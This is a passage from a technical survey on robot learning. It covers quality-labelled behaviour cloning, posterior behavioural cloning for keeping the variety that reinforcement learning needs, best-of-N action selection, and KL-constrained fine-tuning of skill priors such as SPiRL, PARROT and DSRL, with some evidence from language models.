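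In April 2026, Ai and colleagues replaced the single advantage label with three descriptions of each episode:

| Label | Value in training | Value at run time |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Episode length, in bins of 500 steps | 15th percentile of lengths for the task |
| Quality | A person's score from 1 to 5 | 5 |
| Mistake | Whether a person marked a mistake in this segment | False |

An episode of 1,750 to 2,250 steps gets the speed label 2,000. At 50 commands a second, each speed label covers a ten-second range of episode lengths. Training leaves out all three labels 15% of the time and each one separately another 5% of the time, so the model can run with any combination of them.

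The team used guidance weights of 1.3, 1.7 and 2.2 to strengthen the request. Their formula adds the guidance on top of the labelled prediction, so these weights correspond to $\beta=2.3$, 2.7 and 3.2 in the formula above. Amin and colleagues, who use that formula, recommend 1.5 to 2.5 and warn that high values push actions towards the edge of what the model has learned, which can make the robot move too aggressively. Because the two formulas differ, a weight copied from one to the other has to be converted first.

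Labels allowed the team to train on failed demonstrations and on episodes from earlier models, including those from π*0.6's reinforcement learning. The resulting general model matched the specialists on their own tasks without further training for each task. It completed more tasks per hour than the specialists on varied laundry and box building.

Two ablations help explain this result. Removing the labels made the model worse on all the specialists' tasks, as did removing the autonomous episodes, and in both cases throughput fell most. The second ablation shows that part of π0.7's skill comes from behaviour that other models had already found by trial and error. Labels let a single model learn that behaviour, but the experiment doesn't show that it could have done so from labelled human demonstrations alone.

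A further experiment tested whether labels make poor data useful. Ai and colleagues ranked human demonstrations of folding T-shirts and shorts by speed and quality. They trained eight models from scratch, with and without labels, on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the data and on all of it. Adding the poorer recordings could make the models without labels worse, but the models with labels kept improving as the dataset grew, even though its average quality fell. On this task, filtering out the poorer recordings would have discarded data that the models with labels could use.

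Filtering can also remove variety. When the team deleted the 20% of robot data with the most varied tasks, the model did much worse on short tasks it had not been trained on. Deleting a random 20% reduced performance far less.

### Going against the habits in the data

A quality label can't correct a habit that every good demonstration shares. If the best operators always open the cupboard first, the model will do the same when asked for quality 5. The engineer needs a separate input that specifies what to do differently.

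Ai and colleagues tested this with two reversed tasks. In the training data for clearing a table, rubbish went into the bin and dishes into a tub. In the test, they told the robot to put dishes in the bin and rubbish in the tub. They also told it to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although they had only collected demonstrations in the other direction.

π0.7 followed the reversed instructions much better than the company's two previous models did. For the microwave task, it also needed subgoal images, which are pictures of how the scene should look a few seconds later. A separate image-generation model produced them from the instruction. The previous models also differed in their training data and design, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of richer labels. The need for subgoal images does suggest that words alone were too weak to override the habit.

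### An outside test

These results come from a company testing its own models on its own robots, with tasks it chose and data it collected. Yan, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining*, provide a partial check. They trained three VLAs on 5,000 simulated demonstrations by crowdsourced operators, with a quality tag from 1 to 5 on each. They then fine-tuned the models on 24 target tasks, giving every demonstration tag 5, and asked for 5 at run time. Each success rate covers 1,200 trials:

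| Model | Plain cloning | With quality tags |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| SmolVLA | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| X-VLA | 25.8% | 27.8% |

Across repeated training runs with different random seeds, tags beat plain cloning in six of nine comparisons, tied in one and lost in two. For X-VLA, deleting the lower-quality half of the data worked better than tagging in all four matched settings. On a real arm, tags raised success from 31.7% to 32.5%, or two extra successes in 240 trials.

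Asking for the best didn't always help either. After training with tags, X-VLA did better without the run-time tag in all three training runs.

This isn't a replication of π0.7. Yan and colleagues computed their tags from progress in the simulator, and the scores correlated only moderately with human judgements (0.53). They also fine-tuned every model on the target tasks, which may have erased much of what the tags had taught. But many teams will do the same, so they should expect gains closer to these than to those reported for π0.7.

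### Wrong labels and ignored labels

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN*, studied two ways labelling can fail. The first is that the labels are wrong. Subtracting one value prediction from another combines the errors in both, and a small error near the threshold flips the label. On recordings of a robot stacking bowls, labels made in the style of π*0.6 missed 29% of the frames that annotators considered good.

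ALIGN trains a classifier to compare two frames directly and predict whether the second is clearly further along. The training labels come from the order of frames in ordinary demonstrations, so nobody has to label the frames by hand. This classifier missed 21% of the good frames, with almost the same precision.

In the other failure, the policy barely responds to a correct label. A label in the prompt must pass through the language model before it can influence the actions. ALIGN instead feeds the label into every layer of the network that generates the actions, where the label rescales the internal signals.

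The researchers trained policies for two tasks on 100 ordinary demonstrations and 100 containing deliberate mistakes and retries. Each policy had 30 trials per task:

| Training | Stacking bowls | Hanging a key |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| Value-based labels in the prompt | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| ALIGN's labels in the prompt | 70.0% | 40.0% |
| ALIGN's labels in every action layer | 90.0% | 56.7% |

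The difference between the full method and the value-based labels is too large to be explained by chance. With so few trials, the separate contributions of better labels and stronger input are less certain, as Wang, Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. Their value-based method also marked the top 70% of frames as positive, whereas Amin and colleagues report marking 10% to 40%, so the comparison isn't a fair test of the original method.

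A third task, opening a wardrobe door, also tested filtering. Training on all the data without labels gave 34% success over 50 trials. Deleting the 5.7% of frames that the classifier rejected gave 76%, and keeping them with labels gave 86%. Most of the benefit therefore came from identifying the bad frames. The remaining ten points could be chance, though the policy trained with labels was also faster, averaging 43 seconds instead of 51.

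An engineer can check for an ignored label without running the robot by giving the policy the same observation and starting noise twice, changing only the label, and comparing the two action chunks. If the chunks hardly differ across many observations, the label has little effect. The cause may be the network's design or the data. If all the poor recordings come from one kitchen, for example, the policy can learn to ignore the label because the background already indicates quality, just as it can learn to ignore an instruction that the scene already reveals.

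### What labels cost

Speed labels require no manual annotation, because the log already contains the length of each episode. They are sensible to try first, since faster episodes often contain fewer mistakes. Labelling also keeps slow recordings of difficult cases in the training data, whereas a time limit would remove them.

Human scores take more time to produce. One person could watch the 5,000 demonstrations in Yan and colleagues' study in a week, since they last about 35 hours, but watching 10,000 hours would take about five working years. A value function reduces the labelling to one success label per episode, but someone still has to supervise the robot, reset the scene and make corrections. ALIGN's automatic labels are based on the assumption that progress is steady, so like other progress scores they can penalise a necessary wait. *Robo-ValueRL* (2026) also estimates action quality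 automatically and adds it to the instruction as text.

### Asking for more than the data contains

Bayes' rule describes what a policy should do only for labels that occur in the data. If the quickest recording of the mug task took 1,500 steps, the data contain no examples for a request of 500. The robot may move faster, ignore the request or behave erratically. Ai and colleagues chose the 15th percentile of recorded lengths, which keeps the request within the range of the data.

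The dataset may also lack certain combinations of labels and starting positions. It may have many fast episodes and many with quality 5, but no fast, quality-5 episode in which the mug starts behind the kettle. Counting the recordings that match the full request for each starting position will reveal such gaps. An advantage label is less prone to this problem because it compares an action with what usually happens from the same state, so a difficult position can still have positive examples even if no episode that began there earned the top score.

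Labels, like weighting, can't make up for actions missing from the dataset, except where the model happens to generalise beyond it. The π*0.6 robots could improve on their demonstrations because practice added new actions to the dataset. Amin and colleagues relied on randomness in the policy and on human corrections to find those actions, and describe this exploration as largely greedy.

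## Keeping enough variety for reinforcement learning to improve on

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the robot tries during practice. The policy with the best success rate before practice may therefore be a poor starting point if it rarely varies its actions. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that language model checkpoints with higher scores before reinforcement learning could end up weaker after identical training.

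Suppose policy A has memorised its demonstrations. It always puts the mug away when it starts from one half of the positions and never does when it starts from the other half, so it scores 50%. Policy B succeeds 40% of the time from every position. A scores higher, but it fails the same way every time it starts from a position it can't handle. Ten rollouts of B from any one position have a 99% chance of including at least one success. If the robot could always pick the best of four candidate attempts, A would stay at 50% and B would reach $1-0.6^4\approx 87\%$.

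Some reinforcement learning methods learn nothing from A's rollouts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, show this for group-relative methods, which compute each attempt's advantage by comparing its reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the policy. The same happens if every attempt succeeds.

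### Coverage and its cost

Wagenmaker and colleagues define the property that A lacks. A policy $\pi$ covers the demonstrator $\pi_D$ with parameter $\gamma>0$ if, for every state and action,

$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\ge\;\gamma\,\pi_D(a\mid s).$$

A perfect copy has $\gamma=1$. A policy with $\gamma=0.01$ may need 100 times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce a particular action, and in general this multiple grows as $1/\gamma$. On a robot, each sample can require a rollout, after which someone has to reset the scene.

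Coverage compares the policy only with the demonstrator, so a policy that has it may still miss good actions that the demonstrator never takes. Coverage also doesn't guarantee that reinforcement learning will be quick. But Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that, in some tasks, a policy without coverage can't even learn to match the demonstrator.

### How cloning loses actions

Suppose there are four ways to reach for a mug behind the kettle, and the demonstrator uses one of them 10% of the time. If the recordings contain ten visits to that state, the chance that this reach never appears is

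$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35 .$$

A behaviour cloning policy that fits those recordings perfectly then gives the reach a probability of zero, because maximum likelihood strongly protects rare actions that were recorded but does nothing for ones that weren't. In a task with 20 such states, cloning will lose the rarer action at about seven of them. Reducing the chance of losing it at a given state to below 5% takes 29 recorded visits to that state.

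The missing reach may be the only one that works, as in a pair of tasks that Wagenmaker and colleagues construct. If the number of demonstrations $T$ is below $1/(20\varepsilon)$, then at least half the time every policy restricted to the cloned policy's actions earns over $\varepsilon$ less than the demonstrator. They also show that it can be impossible to tell from the cloned policy's rollouts which of two tasks the robot faces, in which case no amount of practice will produce a near-optimal policy.

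An obvious remedy is to make the robot take a completely random action now and then. This restores coverage, but it adds mistakes everywhere, including in states where the demonstrations leave no doubt about what to do. With $M$ possible actions, $S$ states and a horizon of $H$ steps, Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that there are tasks where uniform noise can keep behaviour cloning's guarantee on return only if

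$$\gamma\;\lesssim\;\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{H^2S\log T}{T}.$$

The limit shrinks as $T$ grows, so uniform noise is less attractive with a larger dataset. More demonstrations make the copied policy more accurate, so fewer random actions are enough to become its main source of error.

### The posterior rule

Posterior behavioural cloning adds variety only where the data leave the demonstrator's behaviour uncertain. It starts by assuming that every possible distribution over the $M$ actions is equally likely, then averages those distributions according to how well each explains the recordings. With $n(s)$ visits to a state and $n(s,a)$ recordings of an action there, the result is

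$$\pi_{\text{post}}(a\mid s)=\frac{n(s,a)+1}{n(s)+M}.$$

The missing reach gets a probability of $(0+1)/(10+4)=1/14$, or about 7%, fairly close to the demonstrator's 10%. An action that still hadn't appeared after 1,000 visits would get only 1/1004.

The rule can't tell a useful missing action from one that knocks over the kettle, because both have a count of zero. Using it at every step of a long task would cause too many mistakes. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore mix it with the ordinary cloned policy:

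$$\hat\pi=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{BC}}+\alpha\,\pi_{\text{post}},\qquad \alpha=\frac{1}{\max\{M,\,H,\,\log(HT)\}} .$$

They add a small correction for long tasks with few actions. They prove that this mixture has a guarantee on return of the same order as behaviour cloning's, and that it covers the demonstrator's rarer actions with $\gamma$ of about $1/(M+H)$, ignoring logarithms. No method with that guarantee on return can achieve a $\gamma$ much better than $1/M$ in every task, so the mixture is close to the best possible when there are at least as many actions as steps. Most robot tasks, however, have far more steps than the four actions in this example.

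For example, take a task of 60 decisions with four possible actions each, where any wrong action makes the run fail. The recordings contain 1,000 visits to each of 59 states and ten to the state behind the kettle. If uniform noise is to lower the success rate by at most one percentage point, it can replace only about 1 action in 4,500. The robot then tries the reach missing from the recordings with a probability of about 0.00006, so it needs 1,800 times as many samples as the demonstrator to try it. The posterior mixture raises that probability to $\tfrac{1}{60}\times\tfrac{1}{14}=\tfrac{1}{840}$, so the robot needs only 84 times as many samples, and the mixture lowers the success rate by less than 0.7 points.

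### A version for continuous actions

A robot arm's actions are continuous and its camera images almost never repeat, so there is nothing to count. Wagenmaker and colleagues start instead from a demonstrator whose actions follow a bell curve with a known variance $\sigma^2$ and an unknown centre. After $n$ recordings at a state, with a standard bell curve as the prior for the centre, the posterior policy is the cloned policy plus Gaussian noise of variance

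$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+n}.$$

When $\sigma^2$ is small, this is about $\sigma^2/n$. One recording roughly doubles the variance of the actions, while ten raise it by only about 10%.

The practical algorithm estimates this noise from the disagreement among several networks:

1. Make $K$ versions of the dataset, each by drawing demonstrations (or single state-action pairs) at random with replacement until it is as large as the original.
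2. Train a simple regression network on each version to predict the action from the observation.
3. For each recorded state, calculate the covariance $C(s)$ of the $K$ predictions.
4. Train the diffusion policy as usual, but add fresh noise to each action target, $\tilde a=a+\alpha w$ with $w\sim\mathcal N(0,C(s))$.

Each version of a large dataset leaves out about 37% of the recordings. If many recordings show a similar situation, every version still contains some of them, so the networks make similar predictions. If only one recording shows a situation, the networks trained without it have no example to learn from, so their predictions spread out. The finished policy runs without the extra networks.

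The experiments used values of $K$ from 5 to 100, and $\alpha=1$ usually worked well. Setting $\alpha$ too high hurt the policy both before and after reinforcement learning. Because the noise spreads around recorded actions, it's better suited to finding a slightly different grasp than a new order of subtasks.

### Best-of-N tests in simulation

The main tests used best-of-$N$ sampling, which improves the choice of actions without changing the policy's weights. The robot first collects rollouts, each labelled a success or a failure. A second network, the Q-function, learns from them to predict the return that follows each action. To act, the robot samples $N$ actions from the policy and executes the one with the highest predicted return.

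An action with probability $p$ appears at least once among $N$ samples with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. At $N=32$, the number used on Libero, an action with probability 1/14 appears 91% of the time, but an action with probability zero never appears, so the Q-function cannot select it, however good it is.

Wagenmaker and colleagues trained one policy on 16 simulated Libero tasks, with 25 demonstrations of each, then applied best-of-$N$ to each task separately. The table shows average success.

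| Training | Before practice | After 1,000 rollouts | After 2,000 rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 22.2% | 33.1% | 36.3% |
| Cloning with uniform noise | 20.9% | 43.1% | 47.6% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 23.5% | 55.1% | 63.4% |

The policies' starting scores were within three points of each other, so they were almost no help in predicting the later 27-point gap between cloning and posterior cloning, which is many times the reported standard errors. Uniform noise achieved about two fifths of the posterior method's advantage over cloning, better than the worst-case theory might suggest. It needs no extra networks, so it is a sensible first experiment.

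On robomimic's Can task, with 300 demonstrations, best-of-$N$ reached 84.5% success after 2,000 rollouts when it started from a policy trained by posterior cloning, and 76.9% when it started from one trained by ordinary cloning. On Square the figures were 56.8% and 54.4%, a difference within the variation between runs. Posterior cloning also helped two other fine-tuning methods, DSRL and DPPO, which in some tests needed about half as many samples to reach 75% success.

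The benefit depends on having few demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues limited the data in many of these tests to leave room for improvement. When they varied the number of demonstrations for Square and fine-tuned with DSRL, ordinary cloning matched the posterior method at 50 demonstrations. With that much data, the networks make mostly similar predictions, so the posterior method adds little noise and is almost the same as cloning.

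### Where the variety helps

A more varied policy could help by collecting more informative rollouts or by offering better choices when the robot acts. Wagenmaker and colleagues separated these effects on robomimic's Lift task by using one policy to collect the 2,000 rollouts and another to supply the candidate actions:

| Policy that collected the rollouts | Candidates from cloning | Candidates from posterior cloning |
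|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 68.1% | 82.7% |
| Posterior behavioural cloning | 29.4% | 81.3% |

Success was above 80% whenever the candidates came from the posterior policy, regardless of which policy collected the rollouts. The benefit on this task therefore came from better candidates. Varied rollouts hurt performance when the candidates came from the cloned policy, perhaps because a Q-function trained on widely spread actions is bad at ranking nearly identical ones.

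Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, found a benefit from varied rollouts in a different setting. They observed that a single policy, even a diffusion or flow-matching one, tends to sample a narrow range of actions. A Q-function trained on those actions learns how promising each state is but little about which action to prefer. They instead trained several policies on the same data and began training the Q-function on the policies' pooled rollouts. Across their simulated manipulation tasks, performance after fine-tuning was on average 1.26 times that of the usual approach, which pretrains the Q-function on the demonstrations.

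Both results can hold. In Dong and colleagues' method, a second network proposes small changes to the policy's actions, so the robot already has varied candidates to choose from. The method also keeps learning from new rollouts, whereas the best-of-$N$ test trained its Q-function once. Lift is a single, easy task, and the swap may give different results on harder ones.

### What twenty trials can show

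Wagenmaker and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm. They recorded ten demonstrations of putting a toy corn cob in a pot and trained one policy of each kind. Each policy then made 100 practice rollouts on that task and 100 on a new task, picking up a banana.

| Task | Cloning: before | Cloning: best-of-N | Posterior: before | Posterior: best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up banana | 2/20 | 10/20 | 4/20 | 16/20 |
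| Put corn in pot | 3/20 | 5/20 | 7/20 | 13/20 |

Fisher's exact test shows how much these counts can support. On the banana task, the two best-of-$N$ policies had 26 successes in 40 trials. If the policies were equally good, those successes would fall between them at random, and the probability that $x$ of them went to the cloned policy would be

$$P(x)=\frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{20}{26-x}}{\binom{40}{26}} .$$

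Adding the probabilities of every split at least as unlikely as 10 and 16 gives $p\approx 0.10$. Chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so the 30-point difference in success rate isn't convincing by itself. One more success for the posterior policy would have lowered $p$ to about 0.04. For the corn task, 5 successes against 13 gives $p\approx 0.025$, which is reasonable evidence of a difference.

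The posterior policy did better by a wide margin on both tasks, which is stronger evidence than either result alone. But the differences in starting scores, 2 against 4 and 3 against 7, could easily be chance, so these trials can't show that posterior cloning improved the policy before practice.

The test also treats each trained policy as fixed. If one policy was lucky in its training run, more trials would only confirm that this policy is better, not that its training method is better. Wagenmaker and colleagues also tried several values of $N$ and several lengths of Q-function training and reported the best result for each method, which tends to make both methods look better than they are. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 50% and 80%, a team needs about 45 trials per policy, and ideally more than one training run of each method.

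### The conflict with filtering and sharpening

Filtering demonstrations, weighting them by quality and conditioning the policy on the best quality label all improve the policy by making some actions rarer. This is useful just before deployment, but it can leave too little variety in the policy's actions for reinforcement learning to improve it later.

Deleting half the recordings at random would leave five visits to the state behind the kettle, and the chance of losing the reach used 10% of the time would rise from 35% to 59%. A quality filter could make that loss even more likely, because unusual strategies often look untidy. Weighting also reduces variety. In the two-operator example, five rounds of weighting cut the share of fumbled grasps from 38% to 0.4%. If those had instead been rim grasps, which scored badly on the original task but were essential for a later one, the robot would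 try one about once in 240 attempts instead of once in every two or three.

A team can avoid much of this conflict by training two policies, one for deployment and one for practice. It can train the deployment policy on filtered or weighted data. The data for the practice policy should exclude recordings that no task would need, such as dropped mugs, but keep slow or unusual successes. A single policy trained with quality labels might serve both purposes if the team sets the label to its best value in deployment and omits it during some of the practice.

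It also helps to measure how many starting positions a starting policy can succeed from, as well as its average success. With 200 rollouts, an engineer could run ten from each of 20 positions and count the positions with at least one success. Policy A would score about 10 out of 20, and policy B would nearly always score 20. If a policy fails all ten tries from several positions, a few new demonstrations there may help more than further practice.

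### Evidence from language models

Language models are useful for studying coverage because researchers can sample thousands of attempts cheaply. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with the coverage profile

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=P_{y\sim\pi_D}\!\left[\frac{\pi_D(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right],$$

the share of responses $y$ to a prompt $x$ that are at least $N$ times as likely under the data distribution as under the model. Lower is better. They prove that a good coverage profile is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-$N$ to succeed. In their experiment on a graph-reasoning task, the KL divergence from the data kept improving during training while coverage sometimes got worse. The checkpoint that copies the data best on average can therefore be the wrong one to choose.

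Chen and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood tends to achieve good coverage. This seems to contradict the result for robots because the two results define coverage differently. Chen and colleagues average over the data, so if a response makes up 1% of the data and the model misses it completely, the coverage profile worsens by only one percentage point. Wagenmaker and colleagues require coverage of every action in every state, because a rare action may be the only one that works.

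Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a language model anything its base model couldn't already do. They usually measure this with pass@$k$, the share of problems solved at least once in $k$ attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning score higher at $k=1$, but their base models catch up or overtake them when $k$ is large. That would mean the training mostly makes existing solutions more frequent and loses some rare ones.

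*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the share of 120 competition mathematics problems a small model solved in one attempt from 10.3% to 19.8%. With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 61.6% and the trained model 61.4%. The researchers then had the base model write the answers, but substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. This hybrid kept about nine tenths of the single-attempt gain and solved 67.5% with 256 attempts. Most of the single-attempt improvement therefore didn't depend on losing so much variety.

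The claim that base models overtake their trained versions when given enough attempts is weaker than it first appeared. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, tested nine public models at standard limits on answer length. Only one showed a statistically supported crossover, by a narrow margin, and none did after correction for multiple tests. With a longer limit and 1,060 new problems, two models with 1.5 billion parameters fell behind their base model at between about 10 and 60 attempts, but two with 7 billion showed no statistically supported loss.

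The real losses came from the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model sometimes solved and the trained model never did. For example, the base model solved each of two problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning, one of the trained models solved the first in 105 attempts and the second in none. On problems like the second, the trained models usually repeated a single wrong answer. Yang also found that testing more problems detects such losses better than making more attempts at each, which suggests that robot evaluators should spread their rollouts over many starting positions.

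In other experiments, reinforcement learning has taken models beyond what the base model could practically reach. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups in 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning the model could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. Cai and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, but adding 20 worked solutions from a teacher in each of three rounds raised it to 9.8 points above the base model.

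Qu argues that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do, and tested this in November 2026 with two simple operations on strings of digits. Three small models could perform each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problem that combined them, even in 64 attempts. After reinforcement learning, two of the models still solved none. The third solved 48%, and according to its logs, it had occasionally solved 6 of the 2,000 practice problems before training. One of the two models that had failed was then given 100 worked examples of combinations, which raised its success rate to 6%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 45%.

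A robot that can open the cupboard and pick up the mug, but has never done the two in the order a new task requires, may be in the same position. It is less likely to find the right order by luck, since 256 one-minute attempts take more than four hours even without resets. A few demonstrations of the new order could provide the first successes for reinforcement learning to improve on.

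## Choosing how far reinforcement learning may depart from the copied behaviour

Every method of continuing with reinforcement learning keeps some part of the fitted model fixed, or close to its state after copying. The choice of which part to constrain determines which inherited faults the robot can unlearn. It also affects how many rollouts the robot needs and how erratically it behaves during training, because a tight limit keeps the robot near behaviour that people have already demonstrated.

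### The price of a rare skill

SPiRL freezes the skill decoder and trains only a higher-level policy that picks skills. Its objective is the reward minus $\alpha$ times the KL divergence from that policy to the behaviour prior. Let $Q(s,z)$ be the return that the robot can expect after picking skill $z$ in state $s$. For a single choice, the best policy is

$$\pi^\star(z\mid s)\;\propto\;p(z\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,z)/\alpha\big).$$

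This is the formula for weighting demonstrations by quality, with $\alpha$ as the temperature. But here $Q$ comes from practice on the new task, so a skill that was useless in the demonstrations can become valuable.

A policy that always picks a skill with a prior probability of 0.01 has a divergence from the prior of $\log(1/0.01)\approx 4.6$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is about 0.46 in reward for each such choice. If the rare skill yields 0.46 more reward than the alternatives, the best policy picks it half the time. It picks the skill 17% of the time if the advantage is 0.3, and over 99% of the time if the advantage is 1.

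These penalties add up over a long task. Suppose a new mug task requires picking up the mug before opening the cupboard, and every skill on the way to the mug has a prior probability of 0.01. If reaching the mug takes five choices, the total penalty is 2.3. Completing the task gives a reward of 3, so the policy still scores better by going for the mug. If it takes seven choices, the penalty is 3.2, and the policy scores better by staying with the prior and getting no reward. More training can't help, because failing is now the best solution to the penalised problem. Halving $\alpha$ would halve the penalty, and completing the task would again score better than failing.

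Early in training, the same penalty makes learning possible. Suppose a subtask needs five suitable skills in a row and the prior gives each a probability of 20%. Sampling from the prior produces the sequence about once in 3,000 tries. If the latent space holds 100 equally likely behaviours, sampling without the prior produces it once in ten billion tries.

Starting at the prior isn't enough. Pertsch and colleagues initialised the policy there and then trained it with ordinary soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that rewards randomness instead of closeness to a prior. The policy quickly drifted from the prior and learned much more slowly. A policy trained with the penalty but without the initialisation still learned the tasks, though less stably.

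SPiRL adjusts $\alpha$ automatically to meet a target divergence $\delta$, raising it when the policy's average divergence is above the target and lowering it when the average is below. Pertsch and colleagues used $\delta=1$ for the maze and $\delta=5$ for the two robot-arm tasks. A divergence of 1 allows the policy to always choose a skill with a prior probability of 37%, and a divergence of 5 allows it to always choose one with a prior probability of 0.7%. Since the target applies to the average, the policy can depart a long way from the prior in a few states. In the mug example, seven rare choices out of 60 give an average divergence of only 0.54, so $\alpha$ would fall until the reward for making them outweighed the divergence penalty, provided the robot had found the sequence at least once.

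### What a frozen decoder leaves out

No value of $\alpha$ lets the policy take an action that the decoder can't produce. Each command in the simulated kitchen has nine numbers, so a ten-step skill has 90, while SPiRL's skill code has only ten. The decoder can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible movements. It also runs without looking at the state, so once the robot starts a fumbled grasp it finishes it. (Pertsch and colleagues tried a decoder that does use the state, but it made the later reinforcement learning less stable.)

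Mixing random motion into the block-stacking demonstrations reduced the number of blocks the robot stacked. It stacked 3.5 blocks on average with clean data, 2.0 when half the data was random, and 1.0 when three quarters was random. The best comparison method stacked 1.5 with clean data. SkiP's quality weighting addresses the problem of poor data.

Milder faults did less harm. In the maze, SPiRL trained on data from a cloned policy that hit a wall 2.5 times per run explored less widely than SPiRL trained on expert data. It still learned to reach a distant goal every time, in under a million steps, while a version without the prior hadn't reached the goal after three million steps. Hitting walls was a variation fault, because the data also contained plenty of movements that avoided them.

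A frozen decoder also allows subtasks to be combined in an order that nobody demonstrated. The kitchen data that Pertsch and colleagues used contains no demonstration of the full target sequence, yet SPiRL learned to complete all four subtasks. Each subtask was in the data, so the higher-level policy only had to combine them. Similarly, a robot that always opens the cupboard first should be able to learn a different order, as long as its skills work from the new starting states.

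### An invertible alternative

*Parrot* (Singh, Liu and colleagues, 2020) removes the hard limit on what the decoder can produce. It trains a normalising flow, a network that converts noise $z$ into an action $a=f(z;s)$ and can also run backwards. The noise has as many dimensions as the action, and every action has some $z$ that produces it. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to choose $z$, starting from Gaussian noise so the robot's first attempts resemble the demonstrations.

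Running the flow backwards shows exactly how likely the prior considers any action:

$$p(a\mid s)=p_z\big(f^{-1}(a;s)\big)\,\left|\det\frac{\partial f^{-1}(a;s)}{\partial a}\right| .$$

The first factor is the density of the required noise, and the second corrects for how much the flow stretches or squeezes the space around it.

Singh and colleagues trained the flow on 50,000 simulated trajectories in which a scripted arm grasped or moved an object, then tested it on new objects with camera images and a sparse reward. Learning from scratch failed on every task, and fine-tuning a cloned policy made progress on only two. Two methods based on variational autoencoders started with about the same success rate as PARROT but levelled off much earlier. Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to the flow's invertibility, since an autoencoder may have no code for the action the robot needs.

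But random sampling may still never produce an action that is possible in theory. When the training data contained only grasping, PARROT scored close to zero on pick-and-place tasks, probably because the data never showed the gripper opening to release an object. If opening it requires a noise value five standard deviations above zero, random sampling will produce one about once in 3.5 million draws. A prior trained on pick-and-place worked well for grasping, because picking up an object includes grasping it.

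PARROT also needed thousands of trials per task. *APC-RL* (2026) extends PARROT by training several flows and latent policies, with a higher-level selector that combines them, so the robot doesn't depend on a single prior.

### Loosening the limits on skills

Skill-Critic, the method of Hao, Weaver and colleagues (2023), in *Skill-Critic*, keeps SPiRL's penalty on the choice of skill but also lets practice change what each skill does. The decoder's output becomes the centre of a Gaussian with spread $\sigma$, and a low-level policy $\pi_a(a\mid s,z)$ starts there and pays a penalty for moving away:

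$$\alpha_a\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_a(\cdot\mid s,z)\,\|\,\mathcal N(g(s,z),\sigma^2)\big),$$

where $g$ is the decoder. If the policy shifts its average action by a distance $d$ and keeps the same spread, the divergence is $d^2/2\sigma^2$ at each step. Small corrections are nearly free, a correction twice as large costs four times as much, and halving $\sigma$ also makes the same correction four times as expensive. If a skill closes the gripper 1 cm short of the mug's handle, the robot can learn to fix that without having to relearn the whole reach.

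Training the high-level policy and the skills together can be unstable, because the policy is choosing among skills that keep changing. Hao and colleagues first train only the choice of skill, then let the skills change too. Their method improved both the skills and the final performance in simulated navigation and arm tasks, and it learned a sparse-reward race in the driving game Gran Turismo Sport. Good performance required both updating the skills and keeping them close to the demonstrations.

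SUPE loosens a different limit. Wilcoxson, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Skills from Unlabeled Prior Data for Efficient Online Exploration*, freeze the skills as SPiRL does but drop the KL penalty, because their method worked better without it. They guide exploration with the old trajectories instead:

1. Train a variational autoencoder on short segments of the trajectories, which need no reward labels.
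2. Use its encoder to work out which skill each old segment represents.
3. As the robot practises, learn to predict rewards, and label every old segment with an optimistic estimate that adds a bonus for unfamiliar situations.
4. Train the higher-level policy on equal amounts of old and new experience.

An old recording that passes through an unexplored corner of a maze therefore gets a high estimated reward, and the policy learns which skills lead there. Once the robot has visited the corner and found nothing, the estimate falls. SUPE consistently beat earlier methods across 42 simulated tasks with long horizons and sparse rewards.

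This is consistent with SPiRL's failure without a prior, because both methods use the recordings to guide which skills the policy tries. SUPE's guidance fades as real rewards come in, while a KL penalty with a fixed $\alpha$ never fades. SUPE still can't repair a bad skill, because its decoder stays frozen.

### Steering the noise of a frozen policy

A diffusion or flow-matching policy already turns noise into actions, so it can serve as the decoder. *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025) introduces DSRL, which trains a small policy to choose the starting noise $w$ and leaves the original policy unchanged. The sampler must be deterministic, so that the same observation and noise always give the same action chunk. DSRL only needs to send noise to the original policy and receive actions, so it works without access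 to that policy's weights.

In the two-operator example, 62% of noise draws lead to a clean grasp. If the small policy learns to select those draws, the robot can grasp cleanly nearly every time without any change to the copied model.

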